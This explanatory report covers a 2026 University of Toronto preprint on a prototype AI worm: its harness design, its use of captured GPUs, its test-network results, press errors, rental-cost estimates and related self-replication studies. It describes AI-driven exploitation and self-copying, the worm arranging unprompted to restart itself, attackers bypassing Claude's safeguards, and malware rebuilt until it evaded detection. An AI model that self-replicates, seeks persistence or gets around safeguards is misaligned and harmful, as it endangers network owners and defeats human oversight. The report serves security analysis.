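# Security industry and policy reactions to the University of Toronto's AI worm of June 2026

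## The Toronto worm and how it was reported

The Toronto worm is a prototype computer worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. It uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine, whereas earlier worms repeated one prepared attack. The model can run on hardware that the worm has already taken over. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a preprint by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues dated 2 June 2026, describes the prototype and its behaviour in an isolated test network, the only place it has run. Four of the six researchers work at the University of Toronto, one at the University of Cambridge and one at the software company ServiceNow.

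Security researchers, vendors and officials have argued since then about how cheap such a worm would be, who could build one and how to respond. Much of the argument relies on a few measurements from the test network. Several widely read accounts got those measurements wrong, mostly by small amounts, and some ran headlines about them that the experiment does not support.

### A worm that picks its own attack

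An ordinary worm carries an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, or vulnerability, in software. The usual example is WannaCry, which spread in 2017 through a single flaw in Windows. It hit more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries and held their data for a ransom in bitcoin, according to the New York Times article on the Toronto worm, which The Star reprinted as *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). Any machine with the fix, or patch, for that flaw was safe from the exploit. The patch had been out for months before the outbreak (The Hacker News, 2026), but WannaCry spread as far as it did because so many owners had not installed it.

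The Toronto worm has no built-in exploit. When it reaches a new host (a machine on the network), it gathers information about the software there. The model then picks a possible weak point, writes an attack and runs it. If the attack fails, the model uses the result to try something else. Once the worm controls the host, it copies itself there, and the new copy looks for more hosts. Installing one patch closes only one route. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, says the model interprets what the worm has found and chooses the next action, and that there is nothing magical about the hacking itself.

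The model is a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own equipment. The team withheld the model's name and many working details, but disclosed that it dates from 2025 and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and the worm does this hundreds of times for each target. Infected hosts without a suitable GPU send their questions to infected hosts that have one, so even a printer or camera far too weak to run the model can take part in an attack.

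The worm's harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Small models lose track of long tasks, so the Toronto harness splits the attack into stages and shows the model only what is relevant to the current stage. According to CSO Online's *AI worm prototype shows attackers don’t need Mythos* (2026), programmers who use AI to write code had already met this problem and solved it in much the same way.

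Other researchers had already used the phrase "AI worm" for a different kind of attack. The Hacker News mentions Morris II, a 2025 demonstration in which a malicious prompt copied itself from one AI email assistant to the next. The Toronto worm uses a model to attack ordinary computers rather than AI systems.

Most commentators compared the worm with Claude Mythos, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because hackers could use it to exploit security holes faster than ever before. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, about 40 at first, so that they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws.

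Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, quoted the security specialist Gary McGraw calling the Toronto result "bigger than Mythos" because a generic, freely available model had proved good enough to drive a worm. The comparison needs care because the two systems caused alarm for different abilities. Mythos can find zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker has not fixed because it has only just learned of them or does not yet know about them. The Toronto worm does not find zero-days but, according to Guan and colleagues, uses publicly disclosed flaws that owners have not patched, misconfigurations and common types of weakness, as most real attacks do.

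### The experiment and its numbers

The team built a mock company network called FakeCorp from 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and stand-ins for smaller connected devices. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran the defensive software that a company would normally have. Some of the weaknesses were known vulnerabilities listed in public catalogues, including the flaw that WannaCry had used. The rest were design or set-up mistakes, such as default passwords, which have no ready-made exploits, so the model had to construct its own.

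Three of the hosts had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read published advisories about them while it ran. According to The Hacker News, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on those hosts, so the model's training cutoff was not much of a barrier.

In each of 15 runs, the team started one copy of the worm on one attacking machine, without a map of the network, and let it run for seven days. They counted a host as identified when the model correctly named the planted weakness, as exploited when the worm gained administrator rights, and as replicated when an independent copy of the worm started there. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the team did not rely on its logs alone but inspected each host from outside.

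| Average over 15 runs | Hosts | Share of all 33 hosts | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness identified | 31.3 | 94.8% | – |
| Exploited | 23.1 | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Carrying a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 61.8% | 88.3% |

In the main runs, all inference came from a pool of GPUs that the team supplied to stand in for machines the worm would have captured earlier. The worm therefore did not have to install its own model on a victim's GPU to keep going. The researchers tested that step separately, on hosts where they had already given the worm administrator access, and the worm succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The Hacker News was unusual among press accounts in mentioning both the pool and the separate test.

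The most widely reported percentage was 73.8%, which the preprint presents as the share of the network that the worm exploited. Journalists adopted this description in good faith. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* applied the figure to the whole isolated network. Daily Security Review's *AI Worm Exploits 73.8% of Test Enterprise Network with Free Model* applied it to "a 33-host enterprise test network". Goldman rounded it to nearly three-quarters of the machines.

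The 73.8% figure is the share of hosts with an identified weakness that the worm went on to control. The worm exploited 23.1 hosts on average, out of 31.3 on which it had first identified the weakness. As a share of all 33 hosts, 23.1 would be 70%. The 61.8% figure that usually appears beside it is a share of all 33. The Hacker News distinguished between the two, describing the first as roughly three-quarters of the hosts the worm "actively targeted" and the second as 62% of the full network.

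The discrepancy makes little difference to the number of hosts. If the worm had exploited 73.8% of the network, it would have taken 24.4 machines instead of 23.1, and one extra virtual server should not change anyone's view of the threat. But dividing 61.8 by 73.8 suggests that the worm started a copy on 84% of the hosts it had broken into, when the measured rate was 88%. The counts in the table are therefore a better starting point for estimating how a similar worm would do on a network of another size.

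Single attempts at exploitation succeeded 44% of the time. Most failures occurred because the model wrote a faulty command, even though its plan was sound. The worm still took 70% of the hosts because other copies went back to machines where one copy had failed. CSO Online misread the 44% figure too, applying it only to attempts in which the worm had already found the weakness. That would put the overall success rate near 36%, but the team's figure covers all attempts.

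CSO Online also reported that the worm spread to 27 of the 33 systems over seven days and five generations of copying. Those figures are from a single run, which the researchers illustrated with a diagram, and the article never gave the averages. Its readers would therefore believe that the worm typically spreads to 82% of such a network, when the average run left copies on 62%. The Hacker News described the same diagram incorrectly, giving six to seven generations for a run that had five. The mean across all runs was 5.1 generations, and only two runs reached a seventh.

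### The coverage in order

The New York Times reported the story first, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. The newspaper photographed Nicolas Papernot, the Toronto professor who led the project, on 1 June, so it knew of the work before the preprint was published. Its article dates the preprint to "Tuesday night" (2 June), and Scientific American credited the newspaper on 3 June, so the article must have appeared between the two.

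Gizmodo followed with *‘A Fundamentally New Threat’* at 12:50 pm Eastern time on 3 June, and Fortune published Goldman's article 52 minutes later. The Star reprinted the New York Times article on 4 June. CSO Online published its article on 9 June, and Live Science on 25 June, more than three weeks after the preprint.

The first accounts were the most dramatic. The New York Times opened its article by describing the worm as "quickly spreading mayhem throughout the internet" and able to target any known flaw in the world's computers. The prototype never reached the internet, and it took about five days to spread to half of a network of 33 machines. More than half of its attempts to exploit weaknesses that the team had planted for it to find failed. The article qualified its opening further down, where Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, said that there is usually a wide gap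 between a laboratory result and serious damage in the world.

Gizmodo wrote in its headline that the worm "Might Be Unstoppable". The article itself was less alarming and gave the five-day figure, but it described smartphones and laptops built for AI as an abundant feeding ground for such a worm today. Guan and colleagues had written about a future in which more consumer devices can run language models. The model they used needs a class of GPU found in data centres and high-end workstations. Gizmodo also wrote that the flaw WannaCry exploited "was promptly patched up", as if the patch had followed the outbreak. The patch came first, which is why people still cite WannaCry in arguments about how fast organisations install fixes.

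Goldman's account described the experiment's set-up correctly, including the 15 runs, but got some of the concepts wrong. It said the worm set up "a permanent presence" on nearly two-thirds of the machines, but that figure counts hosts on which a copy started, and the team had deliberately given the worm no means of surviving removal. In two cases the worm did arrange, unprompted, for a copy to restart itself, and the researchers undid it. The article also described attackers getting in without already-known exploits, although known flaws were a large part of what the worm used. It listed Heartbleed among famous worms, but Heartbleed was a vulnerability in a widely used encryption library.

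Scientific American reported in its headline that the worm learns as it spreads, which is true only in a loose sense. The copies keep notes and share the passwords they find, so a later copy may have more information about the network than an earlier one, but the model does not change. The only expert quoted in the article, David Lie, took no part in building the worm but is also a professor at the University of Toronto, so readers got no view from outside the university. The New York Times also consulted Lie, according to the Star's reprint, which identifies Lie as having reviewed the paper.

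Live Science was the last of these to report the story and had more outside experts than most. It gave the main figure correctly, at roughly 62% of the network, but made errors about who did the work and what they used. It described CleverHans, Papernot's research group at the university, as a cybersecurity firm that had developed the worm together with the university. The difference matters when judging motives, because a security firm that announces a frightening new threat usually has a defence to sell. The mistake had spread by the next day, when Lrytas' *Savarankiškai „mąstantis“ virusas* (2026), on a Lithuanian news site, called CleverHans a company.

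Live Science also wrongly said that "open-weight" means the model's training data is public. The term means only that the trained parameters are public, and developers of open-weight models often don't release the data. Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology, one of the experts Live Science quoted, said that a camera becomes "a thinking node" in this design, but the camera does no reasoning itself and sends its queries to a machine with a GPU.

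Some of the exaggeration in the press originated with the university and the research team. The university titled its announcement *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* (2026), and on its web page the team describes every machine connected to the internet as a potential target. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, told Live Science that such a claim is "technically correct and emotionally misleading". He said that any connected device with vulnerable software is open to attack in principle, and has been for decades. But the team also gives the five-day figure on the same page and explains that the worm makes no attempt to hide and uses no zero-days, so reporters could find most of what they needed for an accurate story there.

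Daily Security Review wrongly presented the preprint's findings as "peer-reviewed results". The Hacker News described the paper as under review in June, and Live Science noted on 25 June that it had not yet passed peer review. The team's page calls it a preprint and names no journal or conference. Daily Security Review also wrongly reported that the worm worked exclusively on catalogued vulnerabilities. The worm got into many of the FakeCorp hosts through bad passwords and careless configuration, which no software patch would have fixed.

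## What "zero cost per infection" means

Guan and colleagues wrote that the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero. Marginal cost is what an attacker pays to infect one more machine, excluding the cost of building and launching the worm. The team acknowledges that older worms such as WannaCry also cost their attackers almost nothing to spread after the first infection. But the Toronto worm tailors each attack, which takes a lot of computing power, and the attacker avoids paying for that power only by stealing it.

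### The choice attackers used to face

A skilled team can study one organisation and tailor an attack to it, but this takes so much time and engineering that such teams have concentrated on valuable targets. A conventional worm costs little to spread but cannot adapt to its targets. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm removes this trade-off, because the model tailors each attack and the infected machines supply the computing. An attacker would then have no financial reason to pass over a small company or a cheap device. Guan and colleagues explain on their web page that even a machine with no valuable data could serve as a base for the next attack.

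Adrian Cheek, who researches cybercrime at the security vendor Flare, called cost "the story that matters" in *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*. He wrote that attackers largely ignored many mid-sized organisations because attacking them was not worth the engineering effort. If tailored attacks cost almost nothing, being uninteresting no longer protects an organisation, and its risk depends on whether an attacker can reach it.

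In the University of Toronto announcement, Papernot said that the cost would drop to nearly zero "once a worm is launched". Vazdar told Live Science that the marginal cost falls to "essentially zero". The Hacker News added the most important condition: the worm must capture machines with GPUs before the attacker stops paying per attempt. Gizmodo left out these qualifications and wrote that the worm could take over a network "at almost no cost". The university's announcement has a similar line about launching sophisticated attacks at virtually no cost, so a reader of either could conclude that the whole attack is nearly free.

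An analyst at the research and advisory firm Forrester wrote in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that the victim's machines become part of the attacker's operating budget, while security teams already worry about what they pay to run their own AI agents. The analyst called this asymmetry "brutal". Forrester sells advice on the subject, and the article ends by inviting clients to book a session.

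The comparison is between an attacker's cost for one extra victim and a defender's entire AI bill. Defenders can download small models too, and they pay the same prices for GPUs as anyone else. They probably spend more on other things. McGraw told Goldman that most security professionals know what they should do but chronically lack the money to do it. In the same article, Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the AI security start-up RunSybil, doubted that money is the main problem. Herbert-Voss said most organisations have more flaws than they can realistically fix and struggle to tell which ones would give an attacker control.

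### What the attacker pays before launch

The marginal cost leaves out expertise, development and the first GPU. The university's announcement says that building such a worm still requires technical expertise. Six researchers worked on the prototype, and their time probably cost far more than the computing did.

The worm also needs a working GPU before it can attack anything. The first copy of a real worm would have no earlier victims' GPUs to use, so the attacker would have to obtain a suitable machine some other way.

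For worms like WannaCry, the largest fixed cost was developing the exploit. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "elite exploits" for those that spread without user action, run code with high privileges and work against widely used software. The experts and forecasters surveyed for the report broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the other work on a destructive worm, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. WannaCry's developers didn't have to do this work, because a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within months, attackers had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 worm.

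The Toronto worm avoids the same cost by exploiting published flaws and careless configuration. This makes a worm cheaper to prepare, but each infection takes more computing, and the worm can infect only machines that still have those weaknesses.

### What the experiment tested

Guan and colleagues inferred the zero cost from the worm's design rather than measuring it, because the worm's reasoning in the main runs was all done on the team's own pool of GPUs. The pool had 30 Nvidia GPUs: 20 RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards and 10 older A100s. The 15 runs took place in parallel, so each had two GPUs on average and could process about ten queries at once.

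The team considers this comparable to a worm that has already captured a few GPU machines. But the pool was available from the start, and the researchers concede that a worm beginning with a single GPU might spread more slowly. Infected hosts also sent their queries to the pool through the attacker's first machine. The main runs therefore resemble an attack using GPUs the attacker supplies at least as much as one using stolen GPUs.

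Only 5 of the 33 hosts were designated as having GPUs, and even those had no physical GPU attached in the main runs. The team attached real GPUs for the separate installation test, in which the worm began with administrator access. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). An ordinary copy, which could send its queries elsewhere, started running in 30 of the 32.

Most of the difference came from the software work needed to run a model on an unfamiliar machine. Guan and colleagues think a more mature harness would close much of the gap. The sample is small. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 51% to 82%.

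These results allow a rough estimate of how much computing power the worm could have stolen in FakeCorp. Suppose the GPU hosts were as easy to break into as the others, which the worm exploited 70% of the time, and that it tried once to set up the model on each. It would have finished the week with about 2.4 working GPUs (5 × 0.70 × 0.688), slightly more than the two that the pool provided per run. By the end of the week, stolen GPUs could therefore have kept the worm going at roughly the measured pace, though it would have had less computing power at the beginning.

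That estimate depends on the share of machines the team gave a suitable GPU when it built the network. Guan and colleagues calculate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years and that most of them can hold the model. That total is a poor guide to how many a worm would find in an ordinary office. Forrester's analyst suggested that an attacker could misuse the new "AI PC" on an employee's desk, but a typical office computer has far less GPU memory than the Toronto worm's model needs.

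Stealing computing power can also expose the worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, told Goldman that this kind of worm has to move large model files around the network, which creates unusual traffic that defenders could detect. O'Reilly expects the defenders' advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

### What renting would cost

An attacker who rented GPUs instead of stealing them would have to pay for each infection, and the main runs give enough information to estimate how much:

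cost per infected host = GPUs used × 168 hours × hourly price ÷ 20.4

The 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, an average of two per run. A week has 168 hours, and the average run left copies of the worm on 20.4 hosts.

Peterson (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)*, compared nine cloud providers and found rates from $1.72 to $5.50 an hour, with a median of $3.03. Peterson wrote for Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company. For the A100, Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives a median of $1.94 an hour, but this includes 40-gigabyte versions, which are too small for the model. Thunder Compute lists the 80-gigabyte version at $1.09 to $5.07 an hour, a range that includes Sarı's median.

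| Price assumed | Per GPU-hour | Two GPUs for a week | Per infected host |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000, cheapest provider | $1.72 | $578 | $28 |
| The pool's mix of cards, at median prices | $2.67 | $896 | $44 |
| RTX PRO 6000, median | $3.03 | $1,018 | $50 |
| RTX PRO 6000, dearest provider | $5.50 | $1,848 | $91 |

The calculation assumes that the attacker pays for both GPUs all week, even when they are idle, and that rented GPUs work as well as the team's pool did. It leaves out storage, data transfer and everything the attacker spent before launch. The number of victims comes from FakeCorp, which was deliberately vulnerable and undefended. If the week produced 5 infected hosts instead of 20.4, each would cost about $204 at the median price.

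The $50 cost per infection is an average, and later infections cost more than earlier ones. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, so the first 16.5 hosts cost roughly $44 each. The final two days added about four more, at roughly $75 each, because the remaining machines were harder to break into.

Renting also makes the first GPU a minor expense. An RTX PRO 6000 costs $16,000 to buy, according to Peterson, but about $509 to rent for a week at the median price. Even all the main runs together used little computing by commercial standards. Forrester's analyst calculated a total of 2,520 hours for the 15 runs but mistakenly called it an average. Each run used two GPUs, so the total is 5,040 GPU-hours, which would cost about $13,400 at the pool's mixed price.

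TechTarget described the cost of each infection as zero for the attacker and "considerable for victims". The stolen computing would be a small part of the victims' loss. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage, which works out to around $3,300 for each of the 300,000 machines it infected.

### How much of the saving comes from theft

On a network like FakeCorp, stealing the GPUs would save an attacker about $1,000 a week, which is little compared with what a skilled person would charge for a week of breaking into machines one by one. The attack is therefore cheap mainly because the model is free to download and small enough to run on one GPU. Cheek's warning to mid-sized organisations holds even if the attacker pays for the computing, since $1,000 would rarely deter anyone from attacking a company.

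The broader claim that every connected device becomes a worthwhile target depends more on the attacker using stolen computing power. If each host cost $50 to attack, an attacker would have reason to skip a thermostat unless it gave access to a more valuable target. Stolen computing power is limited too, because a GPU being used to attack a thermostat cannot attack a file server at the same time. The attacker could also use that GPU for something else, such as mining cryptocurrency. Attackers would therefore still have to set priorities, even though they would no longer pay for each target.

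Theft would save far more in a large outbreak. At $50 per host, infecting as many machines as WannaCry did would cost about $15 million in rent. Infecting them within a week at the Toronto worm's pace would take around 29,000 GPUs, which could be hard to find. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand rentals of the H100, another Nvidia GPU that could hold the model, as sold out from February to April 2026. A rental company could also cut off a customer it found running a worm. Guan and colleagues stress that a worm running on its victims' hardware has no central point where someone could stop it.

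A worm that steals its computing would need as many GPUs as the main runs used, which was about one for every ten hosts infected. About one in seven hosts in FakeCorp was a designated GPU host. If only one machine in a hundred had a suitable GPU, a worm running entirely on stolen hardware would have roughly a tenth as much computing per victim, and it would spread much more slowly unless the attacker paid for the rest.

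## Who could build or use such a worm

If a week of computing costs about $1,000 at most, the cost will stop few attackers. They would still need a suitable model, which is easy to get, and the skill to turn it into a worm. People in the security industry disagree about how much skill that takes, though less than their quotes suggest.

### Why a provider's controls do not apply

A commercial model such as Claude runs on servers its provider controls. The provider trains the model to refuse some requests and can add filters that check the rest. It can also limit how many requests a customer sends, or close the customer's account. If a worm relied on that account for its reasoning, closing the account would leave every copy without a model. CSO Online called paid models a point of failure for this reason, and expected AI companies to detect and block any prompts written to get past their safeguards.

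An attacker can run an open-weight model on their own machine or a victim's. The developer never sees the requests, so it can't filter them, and the attacker has no account for it to close. The developer also can't recall copies that people already have, so a rule meant to keep such a model from attackers would have to take effect before release.

A downloaded model includes its refusal training, which is part of the trained parameters. But whoever runs the model can remove that training or work around it, which the University of Toronto announcement mentions as a known risk. Guan and colleagues did not retrain their model, and any refusals its developer had built in did not prevent the experiment.

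Guan and colleagues called provider controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. To make the point, they kept it from using any keys (passwords that let a program use a paid model) to commercial AI services that it might find on infected machines. Papernot was milder in The Register's *Nobody needs Mythos or 0-days to build a chaos-causing computer worm* (2026), saying that the guardrails on commercial models are "essential" but "will not prevent" worms of a similar design.

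A commercial provider's safeguards are "irrelevant" to a worm that is already running on a local model, but they still apply if someone writing a worm wants a commercial model's help with the programming, as they might well do. Guan and colleagues also expect that a future worm could steal keys to commercial services and so depend less on finding GPUs. The provider could cut off those keys, but perhaps not as fast as CSO Online assumed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers attackers' use of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal who used a stolen AI key to attack further organisations for about three weeks, compared with one week for the Toronto runs.

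### Why small models had looked too weak

Evaluations in 2025 gave little reason to worry about AI worms. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models on 86 tasks that a self-copying AI would have to perform, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a copy there. They concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, though the models passed many of the tasks and were improving quickly. Another 2025 assessment, which Guan and colleagues cite, put all 17 models it covered in its "green zone" for cyberattacks because none completed a full attack against up-to-date defences. A model small enough to run on one GPU seemed even less likely to be able to drive a worm.

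By May 2026, some of the doubts about AI worms had shifted from the models' ability to their size. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covered a study in which AI models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. The sceptics it quoted said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would attract attention. One of them, Watkins, said that copying a model as powerful as Mythos in this way was not currently feasible. Models small enough to spread this way were supposedly too weak to hack.

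Guan and colleagues challenged the second belief. They agreed that small models have serious weaknesses, such as losing track of passwords they found earlier, retrying attacks that have already failed and writing faulty code. But they suspected that small models mainly lack knowledge and that their judgement is good enough. A small model may correctly identify a flaw in a website but lack the information needed to exploit it. The harness supplies that information when the model needs it and stops the model from repeating itself.

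The harness, which six specialists wrote, also supplies some of the ability that press accounts credited to a free model. When the model had to install the worm on a new host by itself, it kept making errors. The researchers wrote tools for the routine steps and left the model to handle whatever went wrong. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the hosts it controlled.

Guan and colleagues conclude that the design of the harness limits AI attackers more than the model's ability does. The earlier research they cite partly supports this. One redesigned harness succeeded in 37 of 40 test networks, and another outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a live company network, but both used large commercial models. A third study used a smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, and improved its performance by over 40% with eight GPU-hours.

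In tests earlier in 2026, the security company Forescout found that the newest open-weight models had become much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but that versions compressed to fit on a single GPU still did poorly. The Toronto result differs on these single-GPU models, the type that matters most for a worm. The Toronto team also used a compressed model on one GPU, and its worm compromised 70% of the hosts. CSO Online nevertheless wrote that the Toronto result "largely matches" Forescout's findings.

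The harness may explain the difference between Forescout's results and the Toronto team's, since Forescout's researchers found zero-days when they used a specialised one. The tasks also differed, because the Toronto worm could retry for a week on machines where the team had planted every weakness. Most of its individual exploitation attempts failed, so the team's results before retries were not far from Forescout's low opinion of these models.

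### How much skill it takes

McGraw called the worm "bigger than Mythos" because its model is available to anyone, and told Goldman that such a model "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs". But the university says that building such a worm still takes expertise, and it describes the people who no longer need cutting-edge AI as "highly skilled hackers".

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, described the worm in *Import AI 467* as open-weight models plus "a well-designed harness". That description is correct, and most of the difficulty is in the harness. Clark also wrote that self-sustaining AI viruses "are here" and called the result persistent. Both statements go further than the experiment, because the prototype has only run in a laboratory and had no built-in means of surviving removal.

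O'Reilly told Goldman that AI is "steadily reducing the expertise required" to build autonomous attack tools. O'Reilly was describing a trend, which is compatible with the university's account of the situation in June 2026. Papernot also suspects that time to prepare defences is running out.

Gadi Evron, who runs the AI security company Knostic and helped create an open-source harness for security research, told CSO Online that older models with a harness can come close to Mythos, or beat it, depending on the task. He said new models can then do from a single prompt what previously took a harness. If small models improve in the same way, someone who starts building a worm in a year or two will need to write less of the harness.

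Using a finished worm takes far less skill than building one, because the worm needs no human help after launch. Leaked exploits similarly spared WannaCry's developers some of the work. The need for expertise protects the public only as long as no one who can build such a worm shares it. The Toronto team has kept its code private and is working with the university on a way to vet researchers who ask for it.

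None of these people claimed that a novice could build a worm like this from scratch. There is sharper disagreement about whether skilled attackers have already started. Mike Wilkes, chief information security officer at the vendor Aikido Security, told TechTarget that "we can comfortably presume" they have, because an idea that occurs to a defender will also have occurred to an attacker. According to the university's announcement, Papernot also considers it well understood that such work is happening privately. Neither gave an example. Wilkes's reasoning supports the claim that attackers have had the idea, but building the worm is harder than thinking of it.

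Trevor Horwitz, who holds the same post at the vendor TrustNet, thought it far from certain that a similar worm would appear soon. He expected attackers to use AI for parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance, phishing or choosing an exploit. Wilkes and Horwitz could both be right if attackers have started work on one but are far from finishing. They agreed that security chiefs had no reason to panic.

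### What attackers had done by June 2026

The clearest case before the preprint is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, handled 80–90% of the operation, from reconnaissance to extracting the stolen data. According to Guan and colleagues, the attackers first bypassed Claude's safeguards, and people had to intervene at only four to six decision points per campaign. Claude is a commercial model, not an open-weight one, and Anthropic was able to disrupt the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's service.

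In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported what it believed to be the first zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI assistance. It found the exploit in a script belonging to a criminal group that was planning to use it for mass exploitation. Google also described malware that generates its own commands while it runs, as the Toronto worm does. The Hacker News's account of these findings names no model in either case, so it does not show whether either involved an open-weight model.

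The security company Sysdig documented an intrusion in which the attacker broke into a publicly reachable copy of Marimo, a notebook program for Python, and then used an AI agent to continue the attack. The Hacker News does not say which model the agent used. Guan and colleagues had put a recent Marimo flaw on one of their test hosts, and the worm gained full control of that host in 13 of 27 attempts. A small open-weight model can therefore do at least the first part of such an attack.

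The closest thing to evidence about open-weight models came from Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice-president of research, who told CSO Online that many available models are already good enough to find and exploit vulnerabilities with the right harness. On underground forums, his team saw more attackers turning to open-source and commercial models instead of "underground" ones fine-tuned for cybercrime. Criminals evidently think ordinary models are good enough. But forum discussions show interest rather than a working attack, and the shift was partly towards commercial models.

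The Register was more definite, opening its article with the claim that attackers are already using free models "to hijack networks" and giving the Toronto worm as the latest example. But it was researchers who ran that worm, on a mock network, and the article describes no criminal case.

Public reports probably understate how much criminals use open-weight models. Anthropic can see how people use Claude and publish what it finds, but nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own computer that way. Investigators would have to recover traces of it from a seized or infected machine.

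### From June to December 2026

By early December 2026, six months after the preprint, nobody appears to have publicly reported a worm of this kind in real use. This fits Horwitz's forecast, although a worm still in development would not show up in public reports.

Attackers did hand more of their work to AI over the same period. In its September report, Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Some of its cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to release it. One of them broke into a software provider and extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to keep rebuilding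 the malware until it went undetected. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also highlighted an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates.

Horwitz expected AI to improve pieces of an attack, which looks too modest given these cases. The cases are weaker evidence against the university's statement that a worm takes expertise to build, because the attackers in Anthropic's report used Claude, which doesn't have to fit on one GPU, and people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic also selected the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

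Anyone can now download attack frameworks that, according to Anthropic, reproduce much of the harness from the November 2025 campaign. Someone building a worm may therefore not have to start from scratch. But a harness that works with a strong model under human direction might not be enough for a small open-weight model to operate for a week without human help.

Anthropic also published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which directly tested whether a small model could install itself on cheap household devices and spread from one to the next. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the experiments. In the first, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of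 memory. The model ran slowly on about $825 worth of hardware. The researchers had set this up themselves, so the experiment showed only that such devices can run a model together.

The second experiment tested whether a worm could spread. The researchers put one on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, and tasked it with finding the others, copying itself to them and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence.

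Zhou and Freeman estimate that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Some of the steps already look easy for small models. A 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This supports the Toronto team's view that small models gain a lot from having the right information.

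Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told those programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still had not demonstrated the headline claim. The objection about instructions matters little for criminal use, because a criminal would also tell a worm to spread. The missing login matters more, because the Toronto worm failed most often at breaking in.

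| Test | Worm had to break in | Worm had to install a model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm, main runs | Yes | No | Copies on 61.8% of 33 hosts |
| Toronto worm, separate GPU test | No | Yes | 22 of 32 attempts succeeded |
| Anthropic's test, GLM-5.2 | No | Yes | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |
| Anthropic's test, smaller models | No | Yes | Individual steps only |

Neither team had a small model both break into machines and set itself up on them in the same run. The two studies also meant different things by "small". A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold a compressed model much larger than the 30-billion-parameter models Zhou and Freeman considered, so the Toronto result does not show that a model small enough to run on a few TV boxes could break into anything.

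## Whether the result would hold in a defended network

The Toronto worm broke into most of FakeCorp, a test network that nobody was defending. Most of the outside experts who played down the result did so because of this lack of defense. They accepted that the worm worked there but doubted that it would do nearly as well in a company with ordinary security.

### What the test network left out

Guan and colleagues planted at least one exploitable weakness on every host and used a flat network, in which every host could reach every other. They installed no antivirus, active firewall or endpoint detection (software that watches a machine for suspicious behaviour). They call the flat layout a worst case and the density of weak machines artificial, because a real network would also contain hardened machines that a worm would have to sort through.

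If half of a company's machines had no weakness the worm could use, and it succeeded on the other half at the same rate as in FakeCorp, it would take over 35% of the network instead of 70%. It would probably take over less, because it would have fewer machines to attack from and would waste time on the hardened ones. Even in FakeCorp, the model failed to identify the planted weakness in 18% of attempts, most often because it pursued a flaw that did not exist or focused on a harmless service. On a hardened machine, any flaw it identified would be an error of this kind.

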